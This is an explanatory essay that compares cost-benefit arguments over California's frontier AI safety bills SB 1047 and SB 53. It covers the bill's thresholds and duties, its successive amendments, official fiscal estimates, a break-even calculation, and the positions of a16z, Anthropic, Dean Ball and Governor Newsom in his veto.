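# Cost-benefit arguments over California's frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

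## What did SB 1047 require, and how can its costs and benefits be compared?

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and usually among the most expensive to train. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill. Much of the dispute was about whether a lower chance of an AI-enabled disaster was worth what developers would have to spend and the innovation California might lose, and both sides argued this with very few numbers.

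### What the final text asked of developers

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) sent to the governor applied to "covered models". A model was covered if its training both took more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and used computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. At $1 per 10^18 operations, 10^26 FLOP would cost $100 million, so once computing became cheaper than that, a developer could use somewhat more than 10^26 FLOP and still stay outside the bill.

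Fine-tuning a covered model, meaning training it further on additional data, also created a new covered model if it used at least 3×10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the FLOP thresholds each year, while the dollar thresholds could rise only with inflation. Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, wrote in a statement collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) that models of this scale did not yet publicly exist.

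The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; casualties or damage on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be crimes if a person did them; or other harms of comparable gravity. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. This exclusion made the definition include a rough test of marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools pose.

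Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol (SSP). The SSP set out when the developer would order a shutdown and how it would test for critical harm, including harm that might follow if someone modified the model or removed its safeguards. Named senior staff had to make sure the protocol was followed. The shutdown duty covered only copies in the developer's control, so it did not require a remote switch in copies that other people had downloaded.

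Before release came an assessment of whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, with records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model, or use it for anything much beyond training and evaluation. Other duties recurred:

- a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in January 2026
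- a yearly statement of compliance to the Attorney General, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior
- a report to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident

The developer also had to publish redacted copies of the SSP and the audit report. Other sections protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

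The Attorney General could seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For the cheapest model that qualified by its initial training, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only where the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The bill also listed injunctions and damages as remedies, without stating this condition for them. A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider how its SSP compared with those of developers with comparably powerful models.

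### Three versions of one bill

Many published arguments about SB 1047 address versions of the bill that the legislature had already replaced. The bill Wiener introduced in February 2024 was broader. An early printing, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, would have created a Frontier Model Division inside the Department of Technology, with power to review developers' yearly certifications and charge them fees. In April, according to the committee analyses that CalMatters reproduces, the bill still set no minimum training cost and covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as well as any model likely to perform similarly. A developer could claim an exemption by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability.

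The bill included the $100 million floor by June. That month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) set out amendments that deleted the exemption, moved the Division under a new Board of Frontier Models and added audits starting in 2028. The July 3 version kept the Division and the perjury clause, and required "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk.

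Amendments on August 19 and 22 then removed the Division and its fees from the bill. They kept the Board, with nine members and the power to approve regulations, and redirected developers' reports to the Attorney General. They replaced certification under penalty of perjury with an ordinary signed statement, which removed the bill's only criminal penalties. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law. The $10 million floor for fine-tuning was also added in August, and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and startups, was reduced to a framework that depended on later funding.

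Senate staff said the Assembly's changes "drastically" narrowed what developers had to do. That is mostly fair, but the August text also moved the first audits up by two years and required developers to publish their protocols, whereas the July version required them to file a copy with the Division.

An objection can therefore be sound against one version of the bill but not against another. In April, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, complained that incident reporting was incompatible with open source, because a developer would have to monitor every downstream use, and that the bill didn't define "unsafe" behavior. The final text dropped the "unsafe" wording, counted only incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, and limited reports to the covered model and the derivatives a developer controlled. Some complaints continued after the provisions they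 targeted were gone. For example, the Assembly's analysis of the August 22 text still included a letter from the Chamber warning of "potential criminal liability".

### What belongs on each side of the ledger

The most obvious costs are those of compliance, which include engineers' time for testing, document writing, lawyers and an auditor's yearly fee. The indirect costs could be much larger. A developer might delay or withhold a model, and users would lose its benefits in the meantime. It might decide not to publish an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because it could not recall the copies. Or it might move its work out of California. The jobs and tax revenue California lost would mostly turn up elsewhere, so the loss would be larger for the state than overall. Fines also move money, from a developer to the state, whereas engineers' time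 spent on testing is used up and can't go to other work.

The main benefit of SB 1047 would have been a lower probability of critical harm. Officials and rival developers would also have learned from protocols, audit reports and incident reports what the risks looked like and which precautions worked. This information is useful only if it improves later decisions, so its dollar value is hard to estimate in advance.

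A comparison should count only the costs and benefits that the bill would have added. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made a common supporters' argument when they called SB 1047's requirements "not onerous", partly because the requirements resembled procedures that developers "already claim to implement". If developers really were following these procedures, the bill would have added little cost but also little safety. The argument is stronger if developers were following them but might have stopped under commercial pressure. The bill would then have cost little in a normal year, and its benefit would have come in a year when a company wanted to skip a test.

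### What the official estimates covered

California's appropriations committees estimated how much public spending SB 1047 would require. In May 2024, the Senate committee reported a Department of Technology estimate of more than $7 million in one-time costs and more than $9 million a year after that for the Division and CalCompute together. Its staff also estimated that the perjury clause might cost the courts $66,400 a year if it led to four new charges annually, each with a two-day trial.

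The Assembly committee's analysis of August 7 priced the July version.

| Item | Estimated cost to the state |
|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division and Board | $5 million to $10 million a year |
| CalCompute, first year | about $7.5 million |
| CalCompute, later years | about $7.4 million a year |
| Enforcement by the Department of Justice | high hundreds of thousands to low millions of dollars a year |

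Two weeks later, the bill no longer included the Division. Assembly staff described the Government Operations Agency's costs under the August text only as unknown but potentially significant. The $5 million to $10 million figure still appeared in Senate floor analyses, in one case after the veto, so the best-known official number for SB 1047 is for a body that the final bill did not create.

None of these fiscal sections, as CalMatters reproduces them, contains a figure for what developers would spend or for the harm the bill might avert. The agencies they cite were reporting on their own budgets. The omission follows mainly from the committees' job, which is to protect the state's finances. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, made the same distinction for a later and different AI measure. It estimated the state's costs at tens of millions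 of dollars a year, but called it "uncertain" whether companies would change their research or investment in California.

### Break-even analysis

Federal agencies often face this problem, and they use guidance called Circular A-4, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). When an agency cannot put an important effect into money, the Circular suggests a threshold or break-even analysis. The agency calculates how large the effect's value would have to be for the rule's benefits to equal its costs, then considers whether a value that large is believable.

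The Circular dates from 2003, and OMB replaced it in November 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the new version applied to proposed federal rules from March 2024 until February 2025, when OMB rescinded it and reinstated the 2003 text. Cordes (2026), a peer reviewer of the revision, writes that the Circular framed federal regulatory review through six administrations. It guides federal agencies and never bound the California legislature. The simple sum below does not depend on which edition is in force.

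Let C be the yearly cost of a rule, H the size of the harm in dollars, and Δp the amount by which the rule lowers the yearly probability of that harm. The rule pays for itself if

Δp × H > C

and the break-even point is Δp = C / H. Suppose, purely for illustration, that five developers each spend $5 million a year on compliance, so that C is $25 million. Against a harm of $500 million, the smallest dollar figure in the bill's definition, the rule must cut the yearly probability by 5 percentage points. Against a harm of $50 billion it needs a cut of only 0.05 points, or one chance in 2,000.

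The first requirement is very demanding, because a rule cannot remove more risk than exists. The yearly chance of a $500 million disaster would have to be at least 5% without the rule, and at exactly 5% the rule would have to eliminate it. In the second case, if the starting risk is 0.5% a year, removing a tenth of it is enough. Which case is closer to the truth depends on the harms considered. The bill's $500 million figure was a minimum, and some critical harms would be counted mainly in lives. At an illustrative $10 million per life, 5,000 deaths come to $50 billion. A fuller calculation would add up Δp × H over harms of every size, and the rare, very large ones could easily make up most of the total.

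The same calculation helps show which disagreements about cost matter. Adding the state's $5 million to $10 million a year for the Division and Board raises the break-even point for the $50 billion harm from 0.05 to between 0.06 and 0.07 percentage points. Doubling developers' compliance costs instead raises it to 0.1. Neither increase would change many minds. But if delayed or withheld models also cost users $1 billion a year, again an invented figure, no reduction in the risk of a $500 million harm could justify the rule. For the $50 billion harm, the required reduction would rise to about 2 percentage points, 41 times the reduction needed to offset compliance spending alone.

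## What costs did opponents of SB 1047 predict, and how strong was their case?

The most detailed industry case against SB 1047 is a letter that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) sent to Wiener on August 2, 2024. At the time, the firm managed funds with holdings in nearly 100 AI developers. It was replying to a July 1 letter in which Wiener (2024) accused a16z and the startup investor Y Combinator of describing the bill inaccurately. Both letters predate the August amendments.

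### The constitutional balancing test

a16z (2024) borrowed its framework from constitutional law. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a Supreme Court case from 1970, a state law can fall if it burdens interstate commerce too heavily for the local benefits it brings. The Court's phrase was "clearly excessive", which is harder to show than a16z's version, in which the burdens need only exceed the benefits. The firm called SB 1047's burdens "tremendous" and its benefits to California "essentially nil". With those two inputs, any balancing test gives the same answer.

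a16z claimed that SB 1047 would have no benefits, reasoning that a law aimed at AI developers would add little because federal statutes already make it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or bioweapons, or to mount large cyberattacks. But those statutes punish attackers, and none of them requires developers to test a model before release or protect it from theft. The benefit of SB 1047 would have come from the attacks that such precautions prevented. That benefit might be small, but a16z didn't try to estimate it.

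Wiener also relied on existing law, but to defend the bill. He argued that it created little new liability because anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer for negligence. The firm answered that contracts usually bar negligence claims for purely financial losses. That's a fair point about a developer's customers, but many victims of a critical harm would have no contract with the developer and would be suing over injuries or property damage. Wiener overstated his case too, writing that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe occurred. The bill's text at the time also allowed action over an imminent risk.

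### Would startups have been covered?

Wiener's main reply to the argument that the bill would burden startups was its $100 million floor on training costs. a16z called the floor "largely meaningless" because early-stage AI companies "routinely" had training costs above it. Its evidence was that many startups had raised well over $100 million from investors. But the floor applied to the cost of the computing power used to train a single model. A company that raised $150 million and spent $30 million on computing for each of three models would be well below it.

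Figures from another opponent also suggest that few startups could have trained covered models. NVCA (2024), the venture capital industry's trade association, wrote on August 6 that more than 4,200 Californian AI startups had raised $159 billion since 2020. That averages about $38 million each, for all purposes, over more than four years. A few companies raised far more, and some of those might have trained covered models. Wiener's statement that startups weren't covered was therefore too strong. Zvi Mowshowitz was more accurate in *Guide to SB 1047* when he wrote that the bill would not directly affect "all but a handful".

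a16z's argument about fine-tuning was partly right. Under the July text, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 FLOP created a new covered model regardless of cost. The August amendments addressed this by adding a $10 million minimum for the cost of fine-tuning. But a16z was wrong to claim that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The duties fell on "developers", whom the bill defined as those who did the initial training or fine-tuned above the threshold. A startup making smaller changes had no such duties, because the original developer remained responsible for the result.

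The firm then counted "at least three existing models" above the 3×10^25 threshold: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. Their developers had trained all three from scratch, so the relevant threshold was 10^26 FLOP. Wiener had written a month earlier that no publicly released model reached that threshold. The bill therefore probably covered no existing models.

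After counting three covered models, a16z predicted that the number would at least triple within a year, because the computing power used in training was growing 4.1-fold annually. But that rate measures growth in computing power per model, not in the number of models. It does support a weaker forecast, that more models would probably cross the 10^26 FLOP threshold soon, because developers who had reached 3×10^25 FLOP would reach 10^26 in about ten months at that rate.

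SB 1047's threshold required both 10^26 FLOP of computing and $100 million in spending. Cheaper computing makes the first easier to reach but the second harder. a16z called it a virtual certainty that "a large number of startups" would cross the threshold because of Moore's Law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing, but that does not follow when both conditions must be met. A count of models above 10^26 FLOP would overstate the number covered, and would overstate the number of affected businesses even more, since one developer may train several.

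a16z compared the threshold to 1990s export controls on supercomputers, which would cover a modern smartphone. Unlike SB 1047, those controls had no dollar minimum, and they limited operations per second rather than total operations. At the 15.8 trillion operations per second that a16z gives for an iPhone 14, the phone would take about 200,000 years to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

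The firm also feared that the Frontier Model Division would lower the thresholds starting in 2027. The division could have lowered the FLOP threshold but not the $100 million threshold, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had explained in June. Mowshowitz reports an informal survey in which only about a quarter of respondents were confident of this.

### Lawyers, auditors and a "regressive tax"

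a16z expected compliance to be expensive because the bill demanded cybersecurity protections, detailed testing, yearly reviews and an outside auditor, while no standard measures of AI safety existed for the auditor to apply. Startups would have to pay outside counsel for work that large companies could give to their own legal departments. The letter contains no dollar figure for any of this.

The firm argued that the perjury clause would add to legal costs. An officer would have to swear to a model's risks, which are matters of judgment, and might be prosecuted for omitting a remote one. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, and that a wrong prediction made in good faith is not a crime. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made the same point in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*. He wrote that about half of what he did in an average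 day, such as filling in medical leave forms, was under penalty of perjury, and that a mistaken diagnosis did not send him to jail.

The August amendments removed the perjury clause. They did less to address a related objection that cautious lawyers would pad the yearly risk statement with every conceivable danger until officials learned very little from it. The firm cited research on financial disclosure in which analysts' decisions got worse once companies disclosed too much. The final text still required developers to file a yearly statement, so this problem could have remained.

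Anjney Midha, a general partner at the firm, had made the case about small companies more sharply in June, calling the bill a "regressive tax on AI innovation" in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024). A fixed cost does take a larger share of a smaller developer's spending. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 5% of the computing cost of a $100 million model and 0.5% of a $1 billion one. But a startup training a $20 million model would pay nothing, so the tax would be regressive only among developers above the bill's threshold, and the relative burden would be greatest for a new competitor just above it. Mowshowitz noted that Amazon, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, which would be odd if it shielded them from competition.

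Midha also asked whether the $100 million included data, researchers' salaries, earlier training runs and human feedback. The bill already excluded salaries and data, because the threshold covered only the cost of computing power. It was less clear whether abandoned or repeated runs counted, and a company near the threshold would have needed a lawyer's opinion on that.

Supporters did offer numbers, though weak ones. Alexander wrote that safety testing "probably adds less than 1%" to the cost of training a model at the scale of GPT-5, which was then unreleased. He gave no source, and reasoned partly that every large developer except Meta already did similar tests. Mowshowitz estimated the cost of an audit from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. The market put the chance that an audit would be available for under $500,000 if the bill became law at 81%, though he admitted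 it was "very lightly traded". He concluded that audits were very unlikely to exceed 1% of training costs. Three annual audits at $500,000 each would come to 1.5% of the cost of training a $100 million model, so his conclusion holds only if audits are cheaper, the model is audited for fewer years, or it costs more to train.

Neither estimate includes the cost of security, and neither side priced it separately. The bill required protection against "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services. That protection could easily cost more than the audit.

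None of these numbers is an independent estimate of what SB 1047 would have cost developers. The nearest official figure is for a federal reporting rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in 2024. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S* reports that BIS expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. If lawyers did all the work at $100.61 an hour, a wage that California's economists used for a privacy rule, the total would be about $500,000 a year, or about $34,000 for each of 15 companies.

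Three trade groups told BIS that 5,000 hours was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company, or $8.6 million to $12.2 million for fifteen. These figures are better read as a minimum, because they cover quarterly reports and follow-up questions but not the testing, security and audits that SB 1047 also required. Even at several times the higher figure, direct compliance costs would be in the tens of millions of dollars. Costs of that size would affect the break-even calculation much less than delayed models or lost investment would.

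### Would companies have left California?

a16z predicted that developers would leave the state. Wiener answered that leaving would not help, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California. The firm pointed out, correctly, that the bill contained no such condition. It defined a developer by what the company trained and did not mention where. The firm inferred that courts would apply the law only to conduct inside the state, so that a company could escape by moving. On that reading, however, the direct burden on other states would be lighter, and the constitutional argument would be weaker.

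Opponents who predicted an exodus from California relied mostly on events that were not responses to AI safety laws. Apple had announced a $1 billion campus in North Carolina, Tesla had moved its headquarters to Texas, and San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. A closer parallel came from the European Union, where Apple and Meta had announced they would hold back AI products because of regulation. That shows companies do sometimes withhold products, but neither company was moving its research, and the article a16z cited attributed Apple's decision to the EU's "big tech law".

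*Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), by the consultancy Encina Advisors, concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would close or leave. CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) publicized the finding. The study lists what California stood to lose, including $27.4 billion of startup investment in the Bay Area in 2023 and $1.86 billion in state income tax from one industry category, but it doesn't connect the bill to the loss of any particular share. The tax figure covers 111,259 workers in private research across the physical, engineering and life sciences, excluding nanotechnology and biotechnology, so many of them had nothing to do with AI.

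Encina's study cited an interview with the investor Midha for its claim that startups could not be sure of their exemption. The state's chamber of commerce then presented Midha's opinion as the result of an analysis. The study and the chamber's publication also both describe a rise in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32%, when it is 132%.

NVCA argued more modestly that California relied so heavily on capital gains taxes that "even a slight migration" of startups could hurt its budget. That is plausible, but it depends on startups actually leaving. Parts of the August 6 letter also addressed an earlier version of the bill, quoting the "hazardous capability" certification that the Assembly committee had struck out in June. When NVCA asked Newsom for a veto on September 12, after the final amendments, it still warned of "high compliance costs" without giving a figure.

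The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) used a far larger number. Citing the consultancy McKinsey, it wrote that generative AI "will contribute" $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. According to Encina, McKinsey examined 63 business uses and said that AI "could add" that much across them. To calculate the cost of SB 1047 from this figure, we would need to know what share of the value the bill would destroy or delay, and the Chamber didn't estimate that share.

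Even a small reduction in the total would matter, though. If the bill had cut the lower figure by a tenth of a percent, the loss would have been $2.6 billion a year, far more than any plausible spending on lawyers and auditors. Supporters make a similar omission when they cite the size of a possible catastrophe without estimating how much the bill would reduce its probability.

### Shutdown duties and open-weight models

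a16z read the shutdown duty as reaching every copy of a covered model, including copies that other people had downloaded. The July wording limited the duty to copies "controlled by a developer" for derivatives but not for the covered model itself, so the complaint had some basis. It was still a strained reading, because the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative. The August text added the missing words.

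The firm also warned that hackers could use a shutdown mechanism as a back door. The Assembly committee had already clarified that a developer could build the mechanism into the hardware running a model rather than into the model itself. Mowshowitz accepted that someone might misuse the mechanism but thought being unable to stop a dangerous system would be much worse.

The harder problem was responsibility for what other people did with a released model. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, had centered his opposition on this since the spring. In an email published by the economics blog Marginal Revolution as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill*, he argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool won't be used for crime. He asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had faced jail for failing to guarantee that no one would use their computers in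 serious crimes. A company that publishes a model's weights can't watch users and cut them off, as it could if it ran the model itself. Ball concluded that the bill could make open release of the most advanced models "nearly impossible".

He expanded on this in May in Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047*. Developers could either certify in advance that a model lacked hazardous capabilities or accept duties to monitor and suspend users, and he thought open developers could do neither. He guessed that filing the certification would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, a small fraction of $100 million.

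The word "guarantee" overstated the bill's standard, which was reasonable assurance. But the Assembly committee agreed that it made no sense to certify a model before it existed, and removed that option. The committee also had its own doubts about fine-tuning. The original developer remained responsible for changes that used up to 3×10^25 FLOP, nearly a third of the computing power that brought a model under the bill. The committee noted that GPT-4 had been trained on about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, while OpenAI said that fine-tuning began to change its models' behavior after roughly 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million. The committee wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee safety across so wide a range.

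The August amendments reduced this problem but did not remove it. Developers now had to take reasonable care, and a harm counted only if their model had "materially enabled" it. But the new $10 million floor for fine-tuning protected small modifiers by leaving more of the responsibility with the original developer. Mowshowitz expected 3×10^25 FLOP to cost less than $10 million by 2027. Someone could then exceed the FLOP threshold while spending less than the floor, and the original developer would still be responsible for the result.

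Mowshowitz and Alexander largely accepted that the bill might one day stop an open release. Mowshowitz wrote that it would do so only if a developer could not release the model with reasonable care, and that such a model should not be released. Alexander expected that open release would eventually become impossible for models able to help build nuclear weapons, and thought that was probably good. They therefore disagreed with Ball mostly about how dangerous models would become.

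### Ball's conditions

After the amendments, Ball acknowledged in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that something like the amended bill would be "among the lightest touch ways" of reducing foreseeable harm under three conditions. First, AI would have to be so capable that releasing it without extensive, government-mandated testing was wildly irresponsible. Second, open release would have to be too risky, because anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model. Third, Meta or another rich company would have to be willing to publish its models anyway, putting its business strategy ahead of public safety. He did not believe that this described the world in August 2024, but he promised to change his mind if evidence appeared.

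He also listed objections that he thought the amendments had not resolved. The amendments had removed the Division, but the Board of Frontier Models could still approve guidance that might in time become rules. The Attorney General could demand to see developers' safety plans, which might contain classified information about weapons. The yearly statement would force developers of open models to admit in writing that their models were less secure, and opponents of open release would use the admission against them. He argued that audits and weapons expertise were federal responsibilities. Democrats on the House science committee likewise acknowledged the amendments but still saw "substantial problems" in the bill's basic design.

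These objections vary in strength. The guidance was not binding, although a court might well have consulted it when deciding what was reasonable. The final text exempted developers from duties that conflicted with a federal contract, which answers part of the worry about classified material. The bill's wording made reasonable care the test, which counts against Ball's fear that open developers would in effect face strict liability (liability without fault). His point about the yearly statement is stronger, because an honest developer of an open model would have had to write something close to what he described.

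The weakest part of Ball's case is the rule that policy "should react to known facts". In the earlier illustration, reducing the annual chance of a $50 billion harm by one in 2,000 was enough to justify $25 million of compliance spending. A risk that small could go decades without causing an identifiable event. Ball did not insist on waiting for a disaster, and he would presumably have accepted tests showing dangerous capabilities as evidence. But most of those tests would have to come from the developers, and SB 1047 would have made them compulsory.

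## Why did Anthropic and Governor Newsom judge the same bill differently?

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, already ran such tests voluntarily, and SB 1047 would have required it to run them. On August 21, 2024, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Newsom vetoed the bill less than six weeks later. But Newsom and Anthropic both thought that catastrophic risks were real, that California might have to act without Congress, and that developers should adopt safety protocols.

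### How Anthropic got to "likely"

A month earlier, in a "Support if Amended" letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) had declined to support the bill. It objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement, meaning legal action against a developer before any harm has occurred. The July text let the state sue over an inadequate SSP, and Anthropic thought nobody yet knew what an adequate one looked like. Its own version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was less than a year old, and applying it to a product launch for the first time had "uncovered many ambiguities". Anthropic also thought a new agency that had never built a frontier model might well demand the wrong precautions.

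Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish an SSP but could decide what went in it. If a flaw in the SSP materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic accepted that no court should blame a laptop maker for an attack planned on a laptop, which is close to Ball's point about Apple. But developers can train a model to refuse destructive requests, and Anthropic argued that they therefore have a duty to try.

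| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the August text did |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave some of its powers to the Government Operations Agency |
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or ignored SSPs, false statements and imminent catastrophes | Narrowed the penalties, but let the Attorney General seek court orders over any violation |
| Let courts weigh the quality of an SSP when judging reasonable care | Adopted |
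| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Kept the 72-hour deadline |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept them |

In its July letter, Anthropic had promised its support only if the legislature made every change it proposed. It described the August bill as about halfway between its own version and the original, so its hedged verdict was consistent with that letter. Nathan Calvin, whose organization co-sponsored the bill, acknowledged in The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047* that the company had stopped short of formal support.

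In its August letter, Anthropic (2024) weighed the bill's benefits against its costs and put honesty first among the benefits. Some companies had no SSP, others were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its test results. The bill would also tie a developer's liability to the quality of its SSP, which would reward protocols that worked. Because courts would look at those protocols, companies would have a reason to invest in research on reducing risk as well as in more powerful models.

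Among the bill's burdens, Anthropic worried most about audits. The Government Operations Agency could issue binding rules for auditors, who had to check compliance with the whole bill, including its duty of "reasonable care". An auditor might therefore decide what reasonable care meant before any harm occurred. Developers didn't have to follow an auditor's recommendations, and Anthropic's best understanding was that this would not lead to unnecessary enforcement, but it found the wording ambiguous. Its other concerns were the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm, the 72-hour deadline, the cloud customer checks, and whistleblower protections it considered open to abuse. It expected these burdens to be manageable if the executive branch took a "judicious approach".

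### What the letter can and can't support

Anthropic gave no figure for compliance costs, the probability of a catastrophe, or how much the bill would lower that probability. Its evidence that the burden was feasible came from using its own policy in two product launches. That was better evidence than most participants in this debate had, but Anthropic had already spent months writing an SSP. In its letter, it called the burden feasible "for companies like ours", which doesn't establish what a developer starting from nothing would pay. The two launches also provide little evidence about the cost of the bill's outside audits.

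Neither letter discusses open-weight models, which is a more serious gap. Anthropic's verdict is mainly about direct compliance costs, and its experience with closed models doesn't help estimate the larger cost of models being delayed or never published.

The letter is more convincing on benefits, because Anthropic compared the bill with what companies were already doing. Sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. The bill would have legally required companies without a framework to publish one, and made it riskier for the others to misrepresent theirs.

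Some people who worried about catastrophe thought Anthropic had some of the bill's costs and benefits reversed. The LessWrong forum post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments* argued that the July proposals would remove the bill's main means of preventing disasters. One commenter there argued that liability alone might fail because a developer can lose no more than it owns. A developer worth $5 billion can pay for $1 billion of damage, but it can cover at most 1.25% of a $400 billion catastrophe, so it has far too little financial reason to prevent one. The commenter compared AI developers to nuclear plants, which pay penalties for unsafe practices even when no accident follows.

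This objection is strong because SB 1047 was about the harms that might bankrupt a developer. It also means that the remaining pre-harm enforcement, which Anthropic counted as a cost in its letter, was arguably one of the bill's benefits. Anthropic partly recognized the problem in August, when it suggested insurance regulation as another way to give companies an incentive. Compulsory insurance could help, but only if insurers priced the risk well and could survive the payout.

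### Was Anthropic serving itself?

Critics suspected large AI companies of wanting regulation that would burden their competitors. Anthropic already had an SSP, so a law requiring one would cost it less than it would cost a rival without one. Mowshowitz, and Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, replied that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. The three companies' opposition is good evidence against a plot by the big companies as a group. It's weaker evidence about Anthropic alone, because competitors would also oppose a law that gave Anthropic an advantage over them.

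Any competitive advantage Anthropic gained from the bill would have been small, because OpenAI and Google had similar frameworks and most startups would have been exempt. The bill would also have exposed Anthropic to penalties, audits and liability. Self-interest could just as easily explain the July letter, in which the company asked for less oversight of itself. Anthropic's interests are a reason to discount its unsupported judgments about burden, but they don't explain very well why it judged the bill favorably.

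### Newsom's reasons

Newsom signaled his doubts on September 17, when he spoke of a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", according to the law firm Covington & Burling. In his veto message of September 29, Newsom (2024) instead wrote that the central issue was whether to regulate models by their cost and computing power or by their actual risks. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security".

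He also objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" performed by a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted regulation to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and wrote that "[s]afety protocols must be adopted".

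Wiener replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Those objections are compatible, because if size is a poor guide to risk, a size threshold will miss some dangerous small models and burden harmless uses of large ones.

They don't make an equally good case for a veto, though. Newsom objected that the bill covered too few models, but vetoing it meant that it covered none. His objection supports a veto only if the false sense of security would have done more harm than the bill's precautions did good, perhaps by delaying a better law, and Newsom didn't argue this. Covering small models would also have brought in the startups and academics whom the bill's opponents wanted to protect. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, in a statement Mowshowitz quotes, thanked Newsom for enabling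 "small entrepreneurs and academia" to dominate, although he had just criticized the bill for leaving smaller models out.

Newsom's complaint about basic functions mostly misdescribes the bill. Its duties applied to training and releasing a model, and a business that used a covered model to answer customers' emails had no separate duties for that use. Compliance could still have hurt such a business indirectly by making the model more expensive or delaying it, but Newsom did not estimate the size of that harm or the risk the bill might have reduced.

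Mowshowitz looked for evidence of the bill's cost in share prices. On September 17, the odds of the bill becoming law fell from 46% to 20% on the prediction market Polymarket, and he saw no substantial movement in technology stocks that day or on the first trading day after the veto. He concluded that the bill could not have had a substantial effect on the AI industry. The test is too weak to support that conclusion. If investors had expected the law to reduce the value of the chipmaker Nvidia by 5%, a 26-point fall in its chances should have raised the shares by only about 1.3%, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's movement. The result does count against predictions of ruin for the whole industry, but it is almost no evidence about the effect on private startups or open-weight releases.

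### The best case for the veto

Ball defended Newsom's point about thresholds in the podcast discussion *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). Two weeks before the veto, OpenAI released its o1 models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They were the best available on benchmarks but apparently would not have triggered SB 1047, because much of their improvement came from computing power used to answer questions, and the bill's threshold did not count that. One version, o1-mini, might have been far below the threshold.

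This new evidence weakened the assumption that the most capable models would always be the most expensive to train. But it is a stronger argument for a better threshold than for having no law. Ball himself found the message "very confusing", and so did his host, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein.

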